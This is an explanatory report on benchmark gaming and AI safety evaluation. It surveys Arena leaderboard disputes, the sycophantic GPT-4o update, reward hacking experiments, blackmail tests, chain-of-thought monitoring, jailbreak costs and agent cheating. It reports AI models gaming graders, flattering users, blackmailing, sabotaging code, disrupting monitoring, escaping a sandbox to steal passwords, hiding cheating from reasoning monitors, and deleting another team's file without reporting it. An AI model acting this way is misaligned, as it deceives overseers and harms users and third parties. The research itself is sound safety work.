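In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick. In its announcement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". Readers took this as a score for the model they could download. According to a news report quoted in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* (Tsai, 2025), people then found that Meta had acknowledged in the fine print of its documentation that the public model was different from the leaderboard version, which Meta had "optimized" "for conversationality".

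LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests. The Decoder (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the version that Meta had released. It ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, behind several models that had been available for months. Neowin reports that a Meta executive denied accusations of manipulating the scores. In a statement that Willison also reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and that LMArena was changing its rules as a result.

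People had preferred the experimental version's answers, so its score was accurate for that version, but reading it as the public version's score was a mistake. The drop to 32nd place does not measure the effect of emoticons and formatting alone, because the two versions may have differed in other ways.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) showed how much private testing had taken place. In March 2025 alone, shortly before the Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. From January to March, Google had 10 private versions on the main leaderboard, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

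Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. To see what a developer could gain from multiple entries, they submitted two copies of a Cohere model without telling the leaderboard's operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

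LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so a 17-point difference between identical models is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can enter several times and publish only its best result benefits from this noise. With errors of that size, publishing only the better of two identical copies raises the score by about 6 points on average, and publishing only the best of 27 raises it by about 22.

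The operators, who now call themselves Arena, have the stronger case about luck. Users continue to vote on a model after its release, so the advantage of a lucky start fades. Arena calculates that this advantage averages about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures were inconsistent. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20 versions. As Arena notes, the simulated gain depends on how much the versions' scores are assumed to vary, and the researchers had chosen that number themselves.

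The advantage does not fade if voters really do prefer one version. Arena sees nothing wrong with that, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument holds only if the version voters prefer is also better at other things. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of examples from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the style of the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tests were limited. Arena objects that a language model, not human voters, grades ArenaHard, so the experiment can't show how far a model would climb on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues relied on ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment does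 show that a developer can more than double a score of this kind without improving the model much in general.

Developers don't have equal access to that training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models whose parameters anyone can download shared 29.7%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the large companies happen to have many of them. It also denies that its policy is secret. It published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and says any developer may test as many versions as Arena's systems can handle. By Arena's count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025.

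Arena promised to state that developers may test several versions and to mark models it has retired. If a company tests more than ten versions at once, Arena will also label the released model's score "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private testing, for example three versions at a time, but Arena's initial plans included neither. The "provisional" label is a sensible way to correct scores that are high by chance, but it doesn't address models that developers have tuned to voters' tastes.

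### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

User approval also misled OpenAI during its own training and testing. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

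OpenAI had tested the update offline, using fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, programming and conversation. It had also run an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. The offline results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. But some of the experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to talk to each model before release reported that this one felt slightly off.

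None of these testers had identified sycophancy as a problem, though some were worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published principles discouraged such behavior, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update. By Sunday, two days after the release, it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

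OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial separately. One change added a reward to the model's reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

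This exposes a weakness in hill-climbing that a better test would not necessarily fix. Changes that each raise the score may do damage when combined, so developers also need to examine the finished model carefully, including for qualities that no single change was likely to affect.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI had used in training. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. An independent test would have needed to measure something else, such as whether users still thought a week later that the model had given them good advice.

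The safety tests did not help either. The tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious use, such as requests for dangerous instructions. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release. An update could therefore pass every required test and still be bad for an ordinary user who was angry or upset.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was people's impressions. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. The lack of a sycophancy test was the clearest failure. How much weight testers' misgivings deserve in general is less clear, because OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that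 turn out to be fine.

### How common are such failures?

These cases are known because someone had a reason to look or because the failure was hard to miss. OpenAI's 59.4% figure comes from tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where one would expect to find broken tests. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Users noticed the change in GPT-4o within days, but a subtler one might have stayed in place. OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the preceding year, and outsiders cannot tell whether the others had milder faults.

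The audit of agents' runs by Shao and colleagues comes closer to giving a rate, but its results range from 0% to 67% depending on the benchmark. Five of its sets of runs contained no misleading scores. The 67%, for Frontier Science, counts only runs that passed. Out of all 960 attempts, the figure is about 34%. For another five sets, including SWE-bench Verified at 21.7%, the researchers picked out suspicious runs beforehand, and they say these percentages do not describe the benchmarks as a whole. Some of their counts may also be too low, because their automatic judge missed 9 of the 38 Frontier Science runs in which, according to human labels, the agent had copied its answer from a source.

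*BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often models take optional shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. Seven models took them in 57.1% of runs overall, with individual rates ranging from 20.8% to 76.1%. To estimate how often scores mislead in practice, one would also need to know what share of ordinary tasks contain a shortcut. If models behaved as they did in *BAITBENCH*, about 6% of runs would be affected if one task in ten contained a shortcut, and about 29% if half did.

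The existing audits can't supply that number. OpenAI examined tasks that models had failed or a filter had flagged, and the Berkeley team chose popular or new benchmarks. A reliable estimate would need a random sample of benchmarks, including the private ones companies use to decide whether a model is ready for release.

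## Experiments on training for a score

An audit can show that a published score was wrong, but not how training for that score changed the model. To learn that, researchers have to train models themselves and compare ones whose training differed in only one respect. In the best-known early experiments, the score was itself a product of machine learning.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

No simple program can check whether a chatbot's answer is helpful. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model rates highly. To find out when this training stops making the answers more helpful, they would have to keep asking people to judge the new answers, which is expensive.

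Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of collecting human judgements by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used 90,000 of those choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

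In one method, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other was reinforcement learning. With both methods the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would usually write. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The number α is the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh it. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here only for illustration, the curve looks like this:

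| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, picking the answer with the highest proxy score from 22,000 is no better than picking it from six, although the score itself would be much higher. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it with 60,000 answers.

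The fall in the gold score also rules out the mildest form of Goodhart's law as the explanation. Gao and colleagues prove that random errors following a bell curve, like those in the earlier example of 100 candidate models, could never make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises, so the proxies must have had larger or more systematic faults. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one such fault. A reward model had accidentally learned to score answers highly if they contained an apology, so a chatbot trained on that score can raise it by adding needless apologies.

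Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping the optimisation early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

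Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion. They asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence (d² in the notation above), the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

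√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no reliable gain and may do harm. More data raises this limit only slowly. Ignoring constants, increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by about 11%. The formula closely fitted the measurements, including those where Aouad and colleagues made the gold model's choices noisy, as human choices are.

Other researchers have tried to make the proxy harder to exploit, for example by averaging several reward models or lowering the scores of answers on which the proxy is uncertain. *PIRA* (2025), which proposes its own method, describes many of these remedies as complex and hard to apply. It also objects that keeping a model close to its starting point often leaves some of the model's potential unused.

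Both experiments used a machine as the final judge, so the position of the peak is weak evidence of when human users would start to notice a decline. The shape of the curve is more useful, because the trained models showed the same rise and fall as the content recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.

### Whether gaming a test affects other behaviour

The gold score and the proxy are meant to measure the same quality. Some researchers suspected that training on a faulty score might also change a model's behaviour in situations unrelated to that score.

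For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues wrote more than a thousand short exchanges in which an assistant exploits a weakness in how its work will be marked. The tasks were harmless, such as writing a poem or simple code. They then gave several finished models extra training, called fine-tuning, on these exchanges, and fine-tuned comparison models on honest answers to the same requests. The models trained on cheating went on to cheat at new tasks, and preferred graders who knew less about the subject. GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to marking, such as producing fantasies about becoming a dictator and trying to avoid being shut down.

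That training did not use a score. The models imitated examples of cheating that someone had written for them. A model that learns a trick on its own because the trick raises its score may learn something different.

Models with about equal skill at cheating can also differ in how readily they cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, after fine-tuning on examples of exploits. When told to look for exploits of 13 new types, both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

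In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from the company's real training. They told the model about ways to cheat at the tasks, either in its instructions or through documents in its training text, and it learned to cheat. It also became misaligned, acting against its developers' intentions in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

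Outsiders can't repeat that experiment exactly, because Anthropic hasn't released the model or the tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt it with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models practised on programming-contest problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. They had three ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, such as ending the program before the tests could run.

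Some models read about the tricks in their instructions, which also told them not to use them. Others had learned about them from about 70,000 artificial documents. For comparison, Golechha and colleagues gave other models the same reinforcement learning with the tricks disabled. They then gave the models six tests of misconduct, including whether a model would frame a colleague and whether it would disrupt a system that monitors it:

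| Model | Where it learned of the tricks | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |

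The bottom three rows come from runs that Golechha and colleagues singled out for the most flagrant misconduct. Even so, most of the effect comes from one or two tests. In the first row, the test on framing a colleague accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points.

The comparison models weaken the case a little further. Olmo 7B drifted slightly towards misconduct even with the tricks disabled, so the effect of the cheating is less certain for that model than for Olmo 32B. The documents also made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B significantly more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their own work.

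Learning to cheat led to little or no other misconduct in GPT-OSS 120B. When it learned the tricks from its instructions, its misconduct barely increased. In a run where Golechha and colleagues had accidentally combined the documents with the instructions, it learned to cheat, but its misconduct fell significantly. GPT-OSS 120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, also practised on a more varied set of exploitable coding tasks without any documents or hints. Both learned to cheat often but scored close to zero on the same kinds of misconduct tests.

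### Cheating at a larger scale

The results look more serious for a much larger model trained for longer. In late 2026, researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted workspace, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. One test was based on the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the tests.

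But the trained model behaved well when there was no obvious grader, or when misconduct would not have raised its score. It showed no sign of trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. This pattern fits what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model infers what its grader rewards and acts on that inference. OpenAI notes that several leading models have reasoned openly about their graders during training without being prompted to.

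A reward-seeking model is hard to catch with ordinary safety tests because it will behave well if it guesses that a test rewards good conduct. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admits that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will break the rules to finish it.

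The researchers chose the 80 environments because they were exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how much misconduct a normal training run produces. It does show that the effect isn't limited to small models or to models trained on artificial documents about cheating. It also shows more specifically than the earlier experiments when the danger arises. The model was most dangerous when it had a score to win and the means to win it improperly, which is also the situation of an agent taking a benchmark.

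### Which changes in training limited the damage

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, based on chatbot conversations, repaired their model's behaviour in conversations but not in agent tasks. Three other changes did work, including stopping the model from cheating and using more varied safety training.

In the third, inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat on nearly every task, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible reason is that the model doesn't learn to defy anyone when it has permission to cheat.

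Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method in four fine-tuning experiments. For example, to keep a model from learning to write code that games its tests, they added an instruction to "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to the training examples. Models trained this way learned less of the unwanted behaviour and lost little of the skill that the examples were meant to teach. The method is a backup to preventing cheating, because it limits what a model learns from cheating but doesn't correct a score earned that way.

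The best evidence about ordinary benchmark training comes from the comparison models in the UK study. These were also trained for a high coding score, but without access to the tricks, and most were less inclined to frame a colleague or disrupt monitoring than the models that had cheated. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from rewarding cheating, and little from optimising a coding score with a sound grader. However, the tests cover only flagrant misconduct, so they would miss the gradual neglect of unscored qualities that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory predicts.

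### Training for a safety score

Developers can also train a model to do well on a safety test. Anthropic's tests of "agentic misalignment" place a model in a fictional company where it could protect itself or its goal by doing something wrong. In one test, the model learns that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and could blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials across three of these tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

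In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted temptation and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them, but this reduced misconduct only to 15%.

The researchers then improved the transcripts by giving the model extra instructions while it generated the answers, such as to oppose deception and be open about its uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. The new answers tended to explain why the wrong action was wrong, while the earlier ones had often just ignored the temptation.

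Finally, they tried material that looked quite unlike the tests. In these conversations the user, not the model, faced a dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the model gave advice.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens, or pieces of words) | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
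| The same, with better reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows have the same score but were not equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, covering many situations that neither model had trained on. The model trained on giving advice showed the least misconduct on the audit's overall measure. Training on cases like the test had not reduced misconduct in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

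Anthropic saw the same pattern in a model it released. It had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

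Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%. This suggests that conversations about ethics also needed good reasoning in the advice.

Documents about the constitution also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well. In another experiment, a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the stories involved blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from the same fine-tuning, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. But documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse in work by Tice and colleagues, cited in OpenAI's *How far does alignment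 midtraining generalize?*

These results suggest that training for a safety score is not always futile. Misconduct in the audits also fell when the training taught something more general than how to pass the test. The crucial precaution was to keep the audits separate from the training, as with any held-out test.

Anthropic designed the training, the tests and the audits, and worked mostly with its small and medium-sized models. It had an interest in a good result, although it also published an unflattering one about Sonnet 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also warn that a score of 0% on their tests does not guarantee safety. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) supports this warning. Published a year after the original blackmail tests, it describes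 four further failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail to gaps in Claude's safety training rather than to the training that had made Claude more capable. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and included no agent tasks. One of their reasons is that further reinforcement learning made their models better behaved. But that reinforcement learning used tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about training for capability scores.

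Optimizing for safety scores may soon become much faster. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents working as researchers had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models. It cautioned that the tests are only proxies for real misalignment. It also didn't check whether the improvements last through a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

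### Penalising what a model admits

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers can catch cheating by reading it, because plans to exploit a test often appear there. Google accidentally penalised such plans in a small training run that was not part of any released model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention the cheating rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

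The 61% is not a fall in the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed. Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start and 126 times at the end, in line with the signs of cheating in its solutions. The number of shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A team that used suspicious wording as its safety score would have recorded a large improvement while cheating increased.

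Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the model's reasoning, and the wording in that run stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, though the comparison covers only two runs and Google was studying its own system. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

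A model's reasoning can become misleading even without such a penalty. In the UK study, Golechha and colleagues varied how strongly they penalised a model for moving away from its original behaviour. With a stronger penalty, Olmo 32B still learned to cheat, but more often wrote as though it were solving the problem honestly. It also showed less misconduct in other tests than the version that discussed its cheating. The researchers suggest that it may have memorised the trick without reasoning about it. If so, a model that hides its cheating isn't necessarily more dangerous, but developers who rely on its reasoning would be less likely to notice the cheating.

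## Comparisons across models: does safety rise with capability?

The training experiments followed a few models closely. Researchers can also test dozens of finished models for both capability and safety and check whether the more capable ones are safer.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared safety and capability scores across models because they suspected that many safety tests mostly measure general capability. If so, a developer could train a larger model, get a higher score on a test of "truthfulness", and announce a safety improvement without doing any safety work. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

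### How the method works

Ren and colleagues begin with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability test. They standardise every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with widely spread scores don't count for more than the others.

They then look for the weighted total of the columns that spreads the models out the most. Statisticians call this weighting the first principal component. A model's total is its capabilities score:

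capabilities score = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + …

Here z₁ is the model's standardised score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight, and so on.

Finally, they compute Spearman's correlation between the capabilities scores and the results of each safety test. This correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 100% if both measures rank the models the same way and −100% if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

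An invented example with three models and two capability tests shows the arithmetic:

| Model | Maths | Law | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | −1.87 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 0.50 | 45 | 75 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 1.37 | 60 | 50 |

Model A's standardised scores are −1.22 in maths and −1.41 in law. With two positively correlated tests the weights are always equal, at about 0.71 each, so A's capabilities score is 0.71 × (−1.22 − 1.41), or −1.87. The models rank in the same order on the truthfulness test as on the capabilities score, so the correlation is 100%. On resistance to flattery, B ranks first and C last, so the correlation is −50%. Three models are far too few for a real study, because without ties the correlation can only be 100%, 50%, −50% or −100%.

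Ren and colleagues ran 12 capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8k, on 26 chat models and 27 base models. A single component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models', so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. As a check, they also correlated safety test scores with the computing power used in training and got similar results.

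### Which safety tests followed capability

Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher number means safer. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
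| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| TAP | Resisting attacks written by another model | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
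| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. TruthfulQA scores tracked general capability about as closely as maths scores on the SAT track those on the ACT, another American college entrance exam. The two exams' maths scores have a correlation of 81.5%.

The more capable chat models scored higher on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, but were also more sycophantic. A developer who reported only the ETHICS result would have shown an improvement and left out the worsening behaviour towards users. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may generally correlate more strongly with capability than tests of behaviour do, but they warn against assuming this about any test without measuring it.

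Tests of resistance to attack also gave mixed results. ANLI, a set of questions written to fool the language models of around 2019, had an 81.5% correlation with capability, because later models answered the questions better as they improved in general. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards, had correlations between −28% and −43%. In image recognition, more accurate models did much better on naturally confusing photographs, but not on images that an attacker had altered to mislead them.

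The WMDP result partly follows from the test's design. Its questions cover dangerous subjects and correct answers count against the model, so a model with more knowledge of biology will tend to score worse. The danger is still real, since the same knowledge could help someone build a weapon.

Even the choice of formula can decide whether a test measures safety. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that is equally confident in all its answers, it is

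Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part of the Brier score concerns calibration. A model that is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. A model that is always certain but right only 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Among the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first part alone.

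### How far the results go

The strong correlations are fairly secure. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 82% is compatible with a true value between roughly 63% and 92%. The weak ones are much less certain, since 33% is compatible with anything from about −8% to 64%. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because eight of the 26 models were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and so were not independent of one another.

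A correlation between rankings also does not measure the size of the differences. MACHIAVELLI scores changed little from one model to the next, so the benchmark's correlation of −49.9% reflects a consistent but small decline.

The newest language models in the study date from the first half of 2024. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the study used only models that anyone could download. Developers' safety training has changed a lot since then, so the individual correlations may have changed too. The method is easy to repeat. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety test also report its correlation with capability.

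The figure of "around half" also depends on what counts as a safety test. Ren and colleagues included Chatbot Arena because developers describe training on human preferences as alignment. They included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use it to study how people might supervise systems that know more than they do. Counting both as ordinary capability tests would lower the figure. The researchers were not simply promoting their own work, though, since one of them, Dan Hendrycks, had led the creation of ETHICS, which was among the tests most closely tied to capability.

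A more basic objection is that scores on a test can rise with capability and still measure something that matters for safety. If a larger model repeats fewer medical myths, fewer of its users will come to harm, whether or not the developer was trying to improve safety. Capability also helps a model follow instructions, including instructions to be careful.

Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They respond that if more capable models will improve on some quality anyway, safety researchers should spend their limited time on the problems that larger models will still have. In the abstract of the published version, they write that research should prioritize measures "not highly correlated with scale". They add that an improvement in one quality need not reduce the overall risk, because the same increase in capability also makes a model more useful to criminals.

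This is good advice about where to look for neglected problems, but it can't be the only guide. Progress through capability alone may be too slow. If a new model repeats medical myths half as often but ten times as many people consult it, five times as many people will hear one. A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a test worthwhile, since random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

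### Similar capability, different security

More recent comparisons have mostly involved leading models. In June, the security company F5 (2026) reported that capability no longer predicted a model's place in its security ranking. In July, its research unit, F5 Labs (2026), found that the latest flagship models scored between roughly 38% and 53% on its capability measure, while their security scores ranged from 16.25 for xAI's Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability but only 46.58 on security.

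These findings don't contradict the earlier study, which compared models with as few as half a billion parameters to models hundreds of times larger. The flagship models F5 tested were all fairly similar in capability, so capability can't explain the large differences in their security. The findings do show that a buyer can't infer a leading model's security from its capability.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques into new attacks, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. For each model, it then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend, in dollars, to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons or hacking.

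Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

According to FAR.AI, these figures assume an attacker with little skill, and an expert who adjusts the attacks can find many more jailbreaks, about ten times as many for some models. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, so surviving the test does not show that a model is secure. Still, it is hard to attribute a more than hundredfold gap to capability when all the models were near the leading edge. FAR.AI says every weakness it found involves a known type of attack that other developers already defend against, and it concludes that the gap comes from how much developers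 have invested in safeguards. This is plausible, though FAR.AI did not measure the companies' spending.

A model's apparent safety also depends on whether anyone is attacking it. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, rates how well models handle hazardous requests. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings under normal conditions, but every model tested did worse when the requests came with jailbreaks. A comparison based only on ordinary requests could make two models look equally safe when one is much easier to attack.

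### Which models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of 17 safety benchmarks for leading models. One of them, part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

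Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 such scenarios, repeating each variant five times:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
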